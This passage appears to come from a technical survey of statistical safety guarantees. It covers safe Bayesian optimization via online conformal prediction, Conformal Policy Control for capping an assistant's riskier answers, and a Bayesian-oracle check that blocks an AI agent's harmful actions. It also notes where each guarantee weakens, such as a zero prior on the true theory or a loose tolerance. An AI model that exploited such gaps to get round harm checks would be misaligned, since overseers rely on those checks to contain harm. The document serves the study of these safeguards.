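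*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumptions about the function that determines safety, but it allows some unsafe tries. If the algorithm learns after each try exactly how safe it was, the share of unsafe tries is at most α at the end of the run. If the feedback is noisy, the share stays within α with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the developer knows a limit on how often large errors occur.

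Such a guarantee is possible because the algorithm starts with at least one setting known to be safe. In 1,000 tries with α = 5%, a crude algorithm could make 50 unsafe tries at any settings and use only the safe setting afterwards. *Online conformal prediction* works more gradually, using feedback on past predictions to adjust the width of later intervals. In a typical version with the same α, an unsafe try increases the algorithm's caution 19 times as much as a safe try reduces it, so the two effects balance when one try in 20 is unsafe.

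Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests many molecules and wants to limit how many of them have side effects. The guarantee suits a search that can continue after a failure. It is a poor fit for the drone because it allows a crash on the first try, which might destroy the drone.

**Limited expected harm.** *Conformal Policy Control* starts with a safe policy and a more ambitious new one. It caps each action's probability under the new policy at a fixed multiple of its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to total one. In the earlier assistant example, the safe policy answers 2% of requests directly and the new one would answer 50%. With a multiple of 5, direct answers get a weight of 5 × 2% = 10% and passed requests keep their 50%. After rescaling, the assistant answers 17% of requests directly. If 6% of direct answers did harm, the cap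 would reduce the harm rate from 3% to 1%.

The developer chooses the cap from the safe policy's records, reweighted as in the previous section. The calculation also includes one imaginary record with the worst possible harm. The algorithm raises the cap in small steps and stops just before the estimated harm exceeds the tolerance α. The resulting guarantee is

E[harm] ≤ α + max(α, M − α) × ε.

M is the worst possible harm score. The last factor, ε, measures instability as an upper limit on the average relative change in the cap when one calibration record is replaced by another. For yes/no harms and a 1% tolerance, an instability of 1% raises the limit on expected harm to about 2%.

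Like the conformal risk control guarantee described earlier, this one holds on average over calibration datasets and requests. It also assumes that the starting policy is within the tolerance and that the mix of requests doesn't change. The theorem uses exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used estimates.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without a cap, over 80% of the proposals soon broke the design rules. The caps kept violations near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the best score, probably because the model wasted fewer proposals. Another experiment, on choosing training data, used a tolerance of 20%, so both experiments used tolerances far above 1%.

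### Bounding harm with a posterior over theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a check that an AI system would run before each action. The system has a posterior over theories of how the world works, each of which predicts the probability that an action does harm. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. It blocks an action if any of these theories predicts too high a probability of harm. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the system keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, by a martingale argument like the one behind the prior-posterior ratio. The actual probability of harm is then never above the most pessimistic prediction among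 the theories kept. But nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory without knowing which theory is true, and if that prior is zero, there is no guarantee at all. In a simulation with ten possible actions, Bengio and colleagues used a uniform prior over 1,024 theories, so a guarantee at δ = 5% requires α below about 0.005%. With α close to zero, the check blocked almost every action, and with α close to one, it allowed frequent fatal ones. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the predicted harm over the posterior. For a realistic system, the true theory might have a prior probability of one in a million or less, and α would then have to be below one in 20 million for the same guarantee.
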